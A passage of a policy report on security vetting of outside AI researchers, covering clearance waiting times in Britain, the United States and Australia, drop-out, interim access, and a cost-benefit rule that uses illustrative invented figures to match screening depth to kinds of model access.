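If the developer believes that Jun's project requires a search of intelligence files, a government must carry out the search and have a legal basis for vetting him. German law allows such vetting for work with classified information and for sensitive posts at certain vital facilities, some of them private. The person must consent, and at the higher levels the vetting usually extends to a spouse or partner. Fine-tuning a commercial model from a flat in Berlin fits neither category, so under present law the developer would have to manage the remaining risk by controlling the access it gives him.

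## How long vetting takes and whom it loses

Even if a government is willing to vet a researcher, the result may come after the research is over. A new American Top Secret clearance takes a contractor about eight months, while Transluce's assessment at OpenAI lasts six weeks. An automated identity check usually takes minutes.

### Current processing times

Criminal record searches are quick. DBS's *Police Performance Information* (2026) gives averages for July 2026 of 0.7 days for a basic certificate in England and Wales and 13.1 days for an enhanced check, which can involve local police forces. A commercial background check takes longer than a record search because former employers and universities have to reply. The nearest British equivalent is the Baseline Personnel Security Standard (BPSS), for which the government keeps no central figures. Security Cleared Jobs' *How long does it take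 to obtain security clearance in the UK*, a job board's guide, estimates that BPSS checks take five to ten days.

UK Security Vetting (UKSV) aims to finish 85% of Counter-Terrorist Checks (CTC) and Security Checks (SC) within 25 days, and 85% of new Developed Vetting (DV) cases within 95 days. It could meet these targets even if 15% of applicants waited a year. The last detailed figures, which the Cabinet Office gave Parliament, show that on 29 February 2024 UKSV was processing 96% of CTC and SC cases and 93% of new DV cases on time. MPs have since asked for average times and the longest wait, but a minister answered in the Cabinet Office's *Defence* (2026) that UKSV was meeting its targets and that more detail could prejudice national security.

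The targets also leave out part of the wait. UKSV doesn't count the time a case spends with an outside body, according to the National Audit Office, and the sponsor may need more time to decide after receiving UKSV's findings. ONR's *Developed Vetting (DV) clearance applications* (2024) says that Britain's nuclear regulator took an average of 12 more days on each DV case after receiving them.

In the United States, the Performance Accountability Council reports that moderate-risk cases, which include Secret clearances, took an average of 85 days from start to finish in January to March 2026. High-risk cases, which include Top Secret, took 148 days. Both averages omit the slowest tenth of cases. ClearanceJobs' *A simple data change could transform the security clearance process* (2026) points out that they also include many military recruits. They are therefore a poor guide to how long civilian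 cases take.

An outside evaluator would probably be vetted as a contractor, and contractors wait longer. ClearanceJobs reports more recent averages of 197 days for Secret and 243 days for Top Secret across all contractor cases. Cases spent over half of that time with adjudicators, after the investigation had finished.

Australia is unusual in publishing medians. AGSVA (2026), its government vetting agency, counts in working days.

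| Check | Latest published time | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Basic criminal record certificate, England and Wales | 0.7 days on average | July 2026 |
| UK CTC and SC | 96% within 25 days | February 2024 |
| UK DV, new cases | 93% within 95 days | February 2024 |
| US Secret, contractors | 197 days on average | 2026 |
| US Top Secret, contractors | 243 days on average | 2026 |
| Australian Negative Vetting 2 (up to Top Secret) | Median of 105 working days, or about 5 months | Year to November 2026 |
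| Australian Positive Vetting (the most sensitive material) | Median of 184 working days, or more than 8 months | Year to November 2026 |

In April to June 2026, high-risk investigations in the United States averaged 67 days without the slowest tenth and 82 days with it. Applicants in the slowest tenth therefore waited an average of roughly 217 days ((82 − 0.9 × 67) ÷ 0.1), or about seven months, before an adjudicator could make a final decision.

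### How the waits have changed

UKSV has fallen badly behind twice since it was set up in 2017. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into national security vetting* (2018) found that UKSV finished only two in ten routine DV cases on time in the spring and summer of 2018. By 2019–20 it was finishing about 87% of new cases within 95 days.

Then demand for DV rose by 57% in 2021–22, as hiring recovered from the pandemic. UKSV started that year with about a third fewer staff than it needed and an IT system that often failed. In April 2022 it finished 7% of DV cases on time. From April to November 2022, 30% of new cases took more than 180 days, compared with less than 4% in 2019–20. The auditors' breakdown implies that the median time rose from somewhere between 61 and 95 days to somewhere between 121 and 150 days.

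In *Vetting better* (Dreghorn, 2024), UKSV's chief executive describes how the agency recovered by hiring staff, borrowing others from the tax authority and centralising tasks such as booking interviews. New DV cases were back on target by June 2023, and the last part of the recovery programme ended in April 2024. Ministers say UKSV has met its targets since.

If an AI programme relied on UKSV, its applicants would wait in the same queue as those from the armed forces and airports. In 2022 UKSV prioritised cases connected with the war in Ukraine and with airport staffing, so other applicants waited longer.

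In the United States, the average wait for high-risk cases, excluding the slowest tenth, fell from 220 days in July–September 2025 to 148 days in January–March 2026. Before that, waits for Top Secret cases had been growing for several years.

The earlier American figures are unreliable. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), an audit for Congress, checked data from seven agencies and found that 86% of the timeliness figures were inaccurate, a third of them by 20% or more. Most of the errors came from one faulty calculation method, which affected 95% of clearances across the government. Much of what officials told Congress and the public from 2020 to 2024 understated how long clearances took. Officials said they had corrected the method for data from fiscal year 2025 onwards, so it should not explain the recent improvement, though a change in the mix of applicants might.

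The improvement may not last. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) counts more than 152,000 open investigations, up from 98,000 in January. The council's main report for the same quarter gives 121,000, which suggests the data still have problems.

Vetting in Australia has become slower. The median time for Positive Vetting rose from 116 working days in the financial year that ended in June 2026 to 184 in the year to November 2026. The two periods overlap by about seven months, so the most recent cases probably took much longer than either median.

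### Six weeks of work, eight months of waiting

A new applicant's working time on a project is roughly the notice she gets plus the length of the project, minus the time her vetting takes. If the result is zero or less, only people who already have clearance can take part.

The table assumes that a developer gives 30 days' notice and that the researcher applies the same day. The two-week test represents a short evaluation before a model's release. The six-week and four-month projects match the lengths of Transluce's and Apollo Research's pilots at OpenAI. Neither organisation has said that its staff need a government clearance, so the table shows what would happen if they needed one.

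| Vetting | Two-week test | Six-week pilot | Four-month pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTC or SC, 25 days | Whole test | Whole pilot | Whole pilot |
| DV, 95 days | None | None | About 8 weeks |
| US Secret, 197 days | None | None | None |
| US Top Secret, 243 days | None | None | None |

Someone who needed SC and had only a week's notice would also miss the two-week test. The British rows are based on UKSV exactly meeting its target times, so some applicants would be cleared sooner and others much later.

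The AI Security Institute made a 2026 security engineer's appointment conditional on Security Check (SC) clearance. A month's wait for clearance is a small part of a permanent job that may last years, but it could exclude a visiting researcher altogether.

Developers could help by giving more notice. They often know months ahead that they will want an outside evaluation, even if they don't know the release date. Evaluators could submit names and start their checks then, with little risk to secrecy, because a vetting form doesn't have to describe the model.

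### What is known about people who drop out

The best data on applicants withdrawing from vetting comes from Britain, but it is limited. The National Audit Office found that cancellations of Developed Vetting (DV) requests were 19% higher in April to November 2022 than in the same months of 2021. UK Security Vetting (UKSV) told the auditors that applicants had most likely found another job.

UKSV also had twice as many DV cases open in 2022 as in the spring of 2021, so the share of waiting applicants who dropped out may not have risen. Measuring the effect of delay would require following a group of applicants and recording when and why they dropped out.

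In 2018 the Cabinet Office estimated that inefficiencies caused by slow vetting cost the bodies that used UKSV £17 million a year, or about £100 for each of the roughly 170,000 cases considered in 2017–18. A few long DV cases probably accounted for most of the cost. The estimate comes from a business case for reforming the vetting system, so officials had a reason not to make it too low. The audit does not show how much of the £17 million was pay for people who could not yet do their jobs.

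Specialists who never apply are the hardest to count. The Performance Accountability Council says many qualified candidates have given up on government work to avoid the vetting process, but it gives no number and doesn't separate those who disliked the wait from those who disliked the questions. Starting in December 2027, DCSA, the main American investigating agency, plans to survey people who go through vetting. The survey could show how applicants feel about the delay, but it will miss anyone put off before applying.

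The remaining evidence is anecdotal. In Hansard's *United Kingdom Security Vetting* (2025), a minister says that UKSV is processing clearances within agreed times. The MP for Barrow, where Britain builds its nuclear submarines, then says that some of her constituents lost job offers because their clearances took too long. Both may be right, since the targets allow for some late cases. The minister replies that UKSV is still working to make vetting more efficient and more automated. UK Defence Journal's *British defence industry warns of skills shortages* reports a complaint that slow, fragmented clearance stops small firms and new suppliers from contributing quickly to defence projects. A small AI evaluator might have the same trouble, because it can't keep spare cleared staff waiting for a contract.

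No AI company, evaluator or government institute appears to have published how many researchers gave up on deep access because of screening. The fall in pathogen papers per dollar after 2002 and the fears reported by scientists of Chinese descent suggest that controls can put researchers off, but neither isolates the effect of waiting. Developers could collect this data with little effort by recording how many people they invite, how many start the checks, how long each check takes and how many withdraw.

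#### An illustration with an invented rate

Suppose 5% of the candidates still waiting leave each month. About 74% (0.95^6) would remain after six months and 66% after eight, which is roughly how long a contractor waits for Top Secret clearance. Cutting the wait to three months would keep 86%.

Losing candidates hurts teams more than these percentages suggest. Apollo sent six people to OpenAI, and METR has six at Anthropic. If six candidates each decided independently whether to wait, the chance that all six would still be available after six months would be about 16%. An evaluator might easily replace one generalist, but losing the only person who knows how to read a model's activations could end the project.

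The real rate could be higher than 5%, because AI researchers tend to have other offers, or lower, because people who care a lot about safety may be willing to wait. Those with the best alternatives will probably leave first, so the researchers lost may be more skilled than average.

### Who bears the loss

When an appointment depends on clearance, the candidate has to stay in her old job or live without a salary while she waits. If she starts before she is cleared, her employer pays her salary while they wait. A specialist on £105,000, within the range AISI advertised for its security engineer, costs about £27,000 in salary over 95 days. That money is wasted only to the extent that she has nothing useful to do.

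Someone whose visa depends on having a job may be unable to wait between jobs for vetting to finish. Independent researchers have a similar problem if their grant starts on a fixed date. A large contractor can move a waiting employee to another project, which may be one reason established suppliers find clearance easier to manage.

Official data on how different groups fare are very scarce. In April 2026 an MP asked how many DV applicants had been approved, approved with risk management, or refused or withdrawn in 2025. The minister's answer described the process but didn't give those totals or a breakdown by ethnicity, nationality or criminal record (Cabinet Office, 2026). Dreghorn recalls that when she took over UKSV in 2021, people complained of too little attention to diversity and inclusion, but these complaints are not evidence that results were unequal.

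Delay could produce unequal results even if vetting officers refused nobody. UKSV says assessments take longer for applicants with more complex backgrounds. Records from abroad are harder to get, and an investigator may need to ask about foreign relatives or an old conviction. Vera, the invented applicant with an aunt in St Petersburg, would be more likely than most to be in the slowest tenth of cases.

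At the invented 5% rate, about 89% of candidates would still be available after a 67-day investigation, which is the American high-risk average excluding the slowest tenth, but only about 69% would be available after 217 days. If people with foreign families made up much of the slow group, a smaller share of them would reach the job, even though they were as patient as other candidates and nobody had found anything wrong with them. This difference would not appear in a count of refusals.

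Automation may widen this gap. By June 2026, 39 American agencies were using software to approve simpler cases, which the Performance Accountability Council says gets people to work weeks sooner. Complicated cases still need a human adjudicator. They may also move faster if the software frees adjudicators' time, but the average wait could fall a long way even if they don't. Agencies should therefore publish separate waiting times for people who have lived abroad, have close foreign relatives or have a criminal record, using groups large enough to protect individuals' privacy.

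### Starting before the vetting is finished

The American government already routinely grants interim access. About 80% of the people it vets can start work on a preliminary decision, according to the council's supplemental metrics, though only about half of agencies supplied data. Officials check the applicant's forms, fingerprints and the few records most likely to reveal a problem, while the full investigation continues. From April to June 2026, preliminary decisions took an average of 11 days for moderate-risk posts and 24 for high-risk ones.

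With those processing times, a researcher with a month's notice could join a six-week pilot on its first day. But a later part of the investigation could turn up something serious after she has begun. Interim access therefore suits work that the developer can stop at any time, such as reading activations through the developer's own interface, but not work that requires handing over weights, which the developer could not recall.

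Interim access may also be hardest to get for the people who need it most. Preliminary decisions depend partly on forms that raise no concerns, so a researcher with a foreign spouse or an old conviction may have to wait for the full result while her colleagues start work.

During the delays of 2017–18, some British departments used a variant, clearing people for SC first so that they could do limited work while DV continued. AISI's biology team takes the same approach with posts that need SC and then DV. This works well if the job includes enough work that requires only SC.

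Researchers can also begin with work that needs no clearance, such as building and testing their tools on open-weight models. That keeps them employed and saves time once they get access. But a refusal after eight months would leave the employer with a specialist who can't do the job she was hired for, so the employer should agree with her at the start on what else she could do. In a six-week project, a newcomer may contribute only the work that needs no clearance, because the project may end before she is cleared.

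### Moving up the queue

UKSV lets each organisation mark up to 3% of its requests as urgent. Its targets for these requests are 10 days for CTC and SC and 30 days for DV. Auditors found that UKSV met the targets consistently from April 2022, but it had first lowered the share it promised to finish on time from 95% to 90%. A small body that requests 100 clearances a year can mark only three as urgent, enough for half of a six-person team.

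Putting some people first slows others down. When UKSV gave priority to new DV cases in 2022, the average time for those cases fell from 177 days in April to 98 in November, while the average for renewals rose from 190 days to 255. Giving priority to a few dozen AI evaluators a year would hardly affect a service that handles about 18,000 DV requests. But every other small group that thinks its work is urgent could make the same argument, so a government would need a reason to prefer AI evaluators, such as a dangerous model that is close to release.

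Better paperwork can shorten vetting without this drawback. American investigators reject 2.9% of cases for problems like missing fingerprints, and each rejection adds an average of 12.5 days. An evaluator could avoid much of this delay by checking its staff's forms before sending them.

### Clearances that travel and researchers vetted in advance

Accepting an existing clearance saves far more time than speeding up a new one. Transferring a clearance within the US Department of War takes up to two days if the new role requires the same clearance level or a lower one. Moves between departments are harder to assess because, as GAO reported in 2024, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had no reliable data on how often agencies accept each other's clearances.

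A problem with a shared clearance can also affect every project that relies on it. If continuous vetting raises an alert about someone, an unresolved query can stop her from moving to a new contract even while she keeps working in her current job. ClearanceJobs reports that contractors told DCSA there was no reliable timetable for resolving these queries. An AI evaluator who relied on one approval at three developers could lose all three projects because of a mistaken record.

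Developers could share vetting findings and still make their own decisions about access. Britain's nuclear regulator, for example, takes UKSV's findings and makes its own decision in 12 days. One trusted body could check a researcher's identity, employment and references, and each developer could then ask only about matters specific to its own work, such as a job offer from a competitor. Rival developers would first have to agree on a minimum standard, and each would probably want to know who was responsible if the shared check missed something.

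A standing pool would go further by vetting researchers before any project exists. Waiting times would then hardly matter, since a developer could choose from people who had already passed. No government or AI company appears to run such a pool for outside AI researchers. If a third of a pool's members were free at short notice, it would need at least 18 people with suitable skills to supply a team of six, and more to be safe.

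Governments normally vet people for a specific post, so members of a pool would need a sponsor willing to put them forward before there was a post to fill. Some would go through an intrusive process and never be called on. That is easier to accept for a background check that takes a week or two than for DV, so a pool could be fairly large if it relied on ordinary checks but would have to stay small if it required high clearances.

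A pool could also leave the same few people assessing every new model and depending on developers for their next invitation, while a newcomer with a better method waited months to join. To limit this risk, the organiser could publish its criteria, admit new members several times a year and reserve some places for people who are not established evaluators. Developers should not choose the members alone, because anyone they left out would have little chance of joining a test announced two weeks ahead.

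## How much screening each level of access justifies

Vetting a pool of researchers in advance would remove most of the waiting, but the pool's organiser would still have to decide how thorough the vetting should be. A check that makes sense for someone who will take away a copy of a model's weights may waste money and drive off willing researchers if it is also applied to people who will only read activations through an interface.

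Experts have rated the risks of different kinds of access, and their ratings are a reasonable starting point for deciding how much to screen. The decision also depends on how many dishonest people a check would catch and how many honest ones it would turn away.

### RUSI's Access–Risk Matrix

In May 2026 Hurel and colleagues published a table of ratings called the Access–Risk Matrix. They developed it through three online workshops between October and December 2025 and asked participants for comments between sessions. The experts they consulted included AI company staff, evaluators, cybersecurity specialists and people from government.

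The matrix covers eight security risks. A high rating means the access is a main route to the harm, which would be much harder to cause without it. A medium rating means the access helps noticeably. A low rating, which the table leaves out, means it helps little or only indirectly. "Reconstruction" means learning enough about how a developer built a model to build a similar one.

| Kind of access | High | Medium |
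|---|---|---|
| Querying the model | Bypassing safeguards | Theft, weaponisation, stolen credentials, lingering access |
| Reading internals, including weights | Theft, accidental exposure | Reconstruction, bypassing safeguards, weaponisation, stolen credentials |
| Changing internals | Tampering, bypassing safeguards, weaponisation, lingering access | Theft, accidental exposure, stolen credentials |
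| System settings | None | Bypassing safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen credentials, lingering access |
| Training data | Reconstruction, accidental exposure | Tampering, weaponisation, stolen credentials |
| Evaluation data and results | Accidental exposure | Reconstruction, bypassing safeguards, stolen credentials |
| Tools and outside connections | Lingering access | Bypassing safeguards |
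| Computers that run the model | Stolen credentials, lingering access | Theft, tampering, weaponisation, accidental exposure |

Taking a copy of the weights seems to justify more screening than changing a copy that stays on the developer's servers, even though changing a model's internals has four high ratings, twice as many as any other kind of access. Someone with their own copy can also change it, and the developer can't stop them.

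Screening appears in the accompanying list of controls only as a safeguard against theft and weaponisation. Most of the other controls limit what a person can do or how long their access lasts. The list has no separate entry for tampering, a main danger of letting someone change a model. Screening might help, because tampering is deliberate, but having a colleague inspect every change before release would probably help more.

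Expert ratings can show where specialists expect trouble and which control suits which threat, but not how often anyone attempts these attacks. Hurel and colleagues describe their ratings as merely indicative and some of the threats as hypothetical. A high rating also doesn't measure how much harm would follow. Querying a model is rated high for bypassing safeguards, and reading its internals is rated high for theft, but a bypassed safeguard may produce one bad answer, while the developer could lose the whole model in a theft.

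Each cell contains a single rating, so readers can't tell how much the experts agreed. An earlier matrix, in IST's *How Does Access Impact Risk?*, came from a similar process of closed working groups, interviews and a survey. Two such panels may agree only because they have read the same papers.

### When a check is worth adding

A developer can compare the harm that a check prevents with the harm that it does. The check is worth adding when

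*p* × *c* × *L* > *K* + *f* × *V*

where, for each applicant:

- *p* is the probability that the applicant would misuse the access;
- *c* is the share of such people whom the check would catch or deter, and whom earlier checks would miss;
- *L* is the loss that one of them would cause despite all the other controls;
- *K* is the cost of the check, including the cost of delay;
- *f* is the false rejection rate, the share of honest applicants whom the check refuses or puts off;
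- *V* is the value of the research lost with each of them.

The left side is the average loss the check prevents, and the right side is the check's average cost. Strictly, *f* applies only to honest applicants, but nearly all applicants are honest.

*L* should exclude harm that would have happened anyway. If a hostile state can already break into the developer's servers, keeping out its agent prevents less harm. A secure enclave can greatly reduce *L*, but not to zero, because researchers remember what they learn. RAND warns in a report that algorithmic insights, the ideas behind a model's design and training, are harder to protect than weights because they are spread more widely.

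Delay can make *f* very large. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and Britain's AISI had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. An eight-day check would have excluded everyone who had not already passed it.

### Three kinds of access, with invented numbers

Nobody has measured most of these quantities, so the figures below are illustrative. Suppose one applicant in 1,000 would misuse the access. Suppose also that each misuser would cause losses, including harm to the public, of $1 million after reading activations through an interface, $30 million after fine-tuning a dangerous model in a sandbox, and $5 billion after taking away a copy of the weights.

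The cost of an audit gives a rough idea of what the research is worth. *Frontier AI Auditing* loosely estimates that a basic outside audit, lasting from a few weeks to a few months, could cost $300,000 to $600,000. For a team of six, the upper figure comes to $100,000 per researcher. The research could be worth much more than it costs if it uncovers a dangerous flaw.

Suppose the developer is considering three checks:

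- identity verification costs $20, catches 30% of would-be misusers and loses 0.1% of honest applicants;
- a background check costs $500, catches 10% and loses 1%;
- a full investigation costs $30,000, mostly in delay, catches 50% and loses 20%, made up of 5% whom it wrongly flags and 15% who give up waiting.

The table applies the rule to each check. For simplicity, it keeps *p* at one in 1,000, though each check would lower *p* a little for the next.

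| Check | Cost per applicant (*K* + *f* × *V*) | Loss prevented: activations | Loss prevented: sandboxed fine-tuning | Loss prevented: copy of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity verification | $120 | $300 | $9,000 | $1.5 million |
| Background check | $1,500 | $100 | $3,000 | $500,000 |
| Full investigation | $50,000 | $500 | $15,000 | $2.5 million |

With these numbers, identity verification is worthwhile for all three kinds of access. A background check is worthwhile for fine-tuning and for a copy of the weights, and a full investigation only for a copy of the weights.

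The result for activations is fairly robust. A background check would be worthwhile only if more than 15 applicants in 1,000 were dishonest, or if the interface leaked far more than the developer expected. The result for a copy of the weights is robust to changes in *p*, because the full investigation would remain worthwhile until fewer than one applicant in 50,000 was dishonest. It is more sensitive to the value of the research, and would change if each lost researcher cost the world more than about $12 million.

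Fine-tuning is the difficult case because the right level of screening depends on how many applicants are dishonest. Even the background check would cost more than the harm it prevented if fewer than one applicant in 2,000 was dishonest, but a full investigation would be justified if more than one in 300 was. Nobody can measure dishonesty among AI researchers precisely enough to tell these rates apart. The developer can more easily measure how dangerous the model becomes after fine-tuning, so it makes sense to base the depth of the check on that.

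Based on the same numbers, limiting access seems a better first step than investigating people. If a researcher can do the work on a sandboxed copy instead of taking the weights home, the expected loss per researcher falls from $5 million to $30,000. That saves almost twice as much as a full investigation would, and the investigation is no longer worth its cost once the weights stay on the developer's servers.

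Screening is less effective when a model has many recipients. With 668 recipients, as Meta's OPT model had, catching half of the would-be leakers would reduce the chance of at least one leak only from about 49% to about 28%.

*L* also changes over time. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* (June 2026) reports that some openly released models were close to the frontier on cybersecurity tests, though closed models kept an advantage in the hardest work. If an open model catches up with the one being protected, an eight-month investigation may be unnecessary by the time it ends.

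### A hundred innocent people for each guilty one

The full investigation in the example flags half of the dishonest applicants and 5% of the honest ones. If one of 1,000 applicants is dishonest, it would flag about 50 honest people and have an even chance of flagging the dishonest one. On average, it flags about 100 honest people for each dishonest one.

Few people apply for deep access, so the staff who run the checks would rarely learn whether the checks work. With 200 applicants a year, the investigation would catch one dishonest person every ten years and wrongly flag about ten honest people every year. If the developer refused everyone flagged, it would turn away about a hundred honest researchers in that decade and probably never learn which refusal had been right.

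Passing the investigation lowers the chance that an applicant is dishonest only from one in 1,000 to about one in 1,900, so the developer would still need nearly all of its other controls.

A second check on flagged applicants would help. Suppose it upholds the flag for 80% of the dishonest ones and 10% of the honest ones. The ratio then falls from 100 honest people for each dishonest one to about 12, though the two checks together catch only 40% of dishonest applicants. This works only if the second check relies on different evidence. If both reviewers are worried by the same relative in Russia, the second will mostly repeat the first one's mistakes.

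Fixed grounds for refusal also produce fewer false alarms than a general search for suspicious signs. The FBI's check on pathogen researchers refused about 0.4% of applicants in 2024. Even if every refusal was a mistake, the rate of wrongful refusals was less than a tenth of the 5% assumed here. But the check may catch far fewer than half of the dangerous people.

The developer can also reduce the harm each false alarm does. If it responds to a flag with a conversation and supervised equipment instead of a refusal, an honest researcher loses some convenience but can still do the work. This approach doesn't work for someone whose project needs their own copy of the weights.

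### The case for heavy screening

People who put security first think mainly about *L*. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to protect American AI systems from theft, sabotage and malicious changes. Level 5 is the highest in RAND's scheme for securing model weights. Personnel security is one of the programme's five parts, alongside hardware, software, facilities and support across the other four.

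*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) sets out what such screening might involve for five tiers of sensitivity. People in every tier complete a "Private SF-86", a long disclosure form modelled on the US government's clearance questionnaire. Organisations check the form against sources that private companies can lawfully use. The top two tiers add interviews with the person and their referees. Organisations repeat the screening every 18 months in the lowest tier and every 13 months in the highest.

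Outside researchers and employees with the same access should probably face the same checks, because the screening itself affects how many applicants are dishonest. A foreign intelligence service that wants a model's weights will look for the easiest way in. If a developer investigates its employees for months but admits visiting researchers after a passport check, the service has a reason to send a visiting researcher. Even if few outside applicants are dishonest today, more could be once the developer tightens its checks on employees.

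However, an intelligence service can choose someone with a clean past, so *c* may be lowest for the most dangerous applicants. The standard states that private vetting is inherently limited and that organisations may need government help. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* reports that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 directed the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with AI companies, and these may include help with vetting staff.

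The standard's lowest tier is harder to justify if it covers people who can only read activations through an interface. Requiring them to fill in a long form about their homes, relatives and debts would prevent little loss, and some would refuse.

A Just Security article proposes more sharply graded checks for foreign employees. Most would need only a check of their immigration status and a search of government lists. Those who query unreleased models, or test whether models can help with cyberattacks or weapons, would also answer questions about travel, business ties and continuing contacts in certain countries. Only the few who could move raw weights or disable safeguards would complete the detailed questionnaire and undergo continuous vetting. The approach would suit outside researchers too, though the middle tier would be slow for an evaluator who has a week to query a new model.

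The grading follows a rule in American arms-export law that nationality alone does not bar someone from access. In June 2026 the Commerce Department relied on nationality instead, telling Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it suspended access to both models worldwide until the department lifted the controls on 30 June.

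Just Security cites an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. Many of them are probably American citizens, but a lasting ban on foreign nationals would still turn away a far larger share of legitimate researchers than any check considered here.

### The case for easier access

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes judging researchers by their conduct. Developers would promise not to sue or suspend anyone who tests a model in good faith and follows set rules, such as protecting users' privacy and reporting flaws promptly. In a dispute, someone other than the developer would decide whether the researcher had followed the rules.

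Companies have suspended researchers' accounts, and one artist who showed that the image generator Midjourney could reproduce copyrighted work repeatedly lost access. Longpre and colleagues also report an impression among researchers that knowing someone at OpenAI made it easier to get into its access programmes. Screening would give companies another chance to favour people they like.

Judging conduct afterwards costs little and turns away almost nobody. It works if the developer can stop a dishonest person before they do much damage, as it usually can with the publicly released systems that Longpre and colleagues had in mind. It may also be enough for some research on activations. It is a poor safeguard for weights, because punishing someone for a leak does not recover the copy. *Beyond the Binary* makes a similar point about licences, citing allegations that Meta's open models were used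 for military purposes although the terms forbade it.

Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) warn in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* that a mistaken release of weights can spread everywhere and last indefinitely. But they also argue that if today's models are fairly safe and later ones are not, now may be a critical period for safety research, and delaying that research could make the later models more dangerous. If so, the rule's *V* may be higher now than it will be in a few years.

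They favour access that a developer can withdraw, such as fine-tuning through an interface. They also want evaluators to test how each kind of access changes a model's harmful abilities and its resistance to attack. The results could replace some of the invented values of *L*. If fine-tuning turned out to add little to what an attacker could do with ordinary queries, the case for a background check would be much weaker.

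Charnock and colleagues consider leaks by evaluators unlikely and think developers can probably manage the risk with methods from other industries, such as screening, escorts and document rooms. They may be right about interfaces and supervised visits, but few other industries give visitors access to an asset that is worth billions and can be copied in full.

### Vouching for organisations

A developer can also leave much of the checking to the researcher's employer. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes to accredit evaluation organisations based on their staff's qualifications and their quality controls. An oversight body, modelled on the one that supervises American financial auditors, could withdraw the accreditation. People without accreditation could still take part in limited roles, such as technical analysis.

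The paper describes four levels of assurance, each requiring more access and better evidence than the last. It suggests that auditors may need security clearances at the highest level, which it describes as infeasible today. It lists background checks and dividing sensitive information among several auditors as simple ways for developers to protect secrets now. But it says intensive vetting is likely to scale poorly, and recommends research into cryptographic methods that would let a company prove a claim without revealing the data behind it.

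Accreditation of organisations would spread the cost of checks over many projects and give developers less say over which individuals assess them. An organisation also has reason to supervise its staff, since it could lose its reputation and future work. Longpre and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for released models, in which universities and nonprofits would approve researchers and answer for any misuse.

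Accreditation provides much less reassurance when model weights could be stolen, because an organisation with excellent procedures can still have a dishonest employee. A nonprofit with a few dozen staff also couldn't compensate anyone for the loss of a model worth billions. Accreditation could exclude small newcomers while benefiting METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, whose staff are among the paper's contributors.

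A developer could combine accreditation of organisations with screening of individuals. It could rely on an accredited evaluator to vouch for most of the evaluator's staff, and run its own checks only on the one or two people who will handle model weights.

### Who should choose the numbers

A developer has poor incentives if it sets the values in the rule by itself. It pays for the check and loses its secrets in a leak, but most of the benefit of outside research goes to the public. Research that embarrasses the developer may even be a net loss to it. So it will tend to screen too heavily when protecting trade secrets. It may also screen too lightly against harms to other people, such as a cyberattack by someone who stole the model.

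RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* asks who sets the tiers of access, by what published criteria, and what people can do if they are excluded. Developers could answer by publishing which checks they require for each kind of access, what losses those checks are meant to prevent, and how many applicants they lose because of them. An outside body could then challenge the estimates, but it would need agreed definitions. RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance*, from an event in May 2026, found no shared working definition of access, risk or suitable safeguards.

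The last table lists the checks that seem justified for each kind of access. Each row adds to the checks in the row above unless otherwise noted.

| Access | Checks that seem justified | Assumption they depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Querying a released model | An ordinary account, with penalties for misuse | The developer can cut someone off before they do much harm |
| Querying a model with weaker safeguards | Identity verification and confirmation of the project | Monitoring detects serious misuse quickly |
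| Reading activations through an interface | The same checks, with a supervisor or employer vouching for the researcher | The weights cannot leave, and someone reviews what does |
| Fine-tuning in a sandbox | A background check, if the model could help with a serious attack | The altered copy cannot leave or reach customers, and dishonest applicants are not much rarer than one in 2,000 |
| Changing a model that the developer will release | Disclosure of outside ties, and a second person's review of every change | Reviewers can recognise a hidden change, which is uncertain |
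| Taking away a copy of the weights | A full investigation with government help, checks for as long as the person holds the copy, and very few recipients | The work cannot be done on the developer's servers, no open model is nearly as capable, and the investigation catches a substantial share of dishonest applicants |
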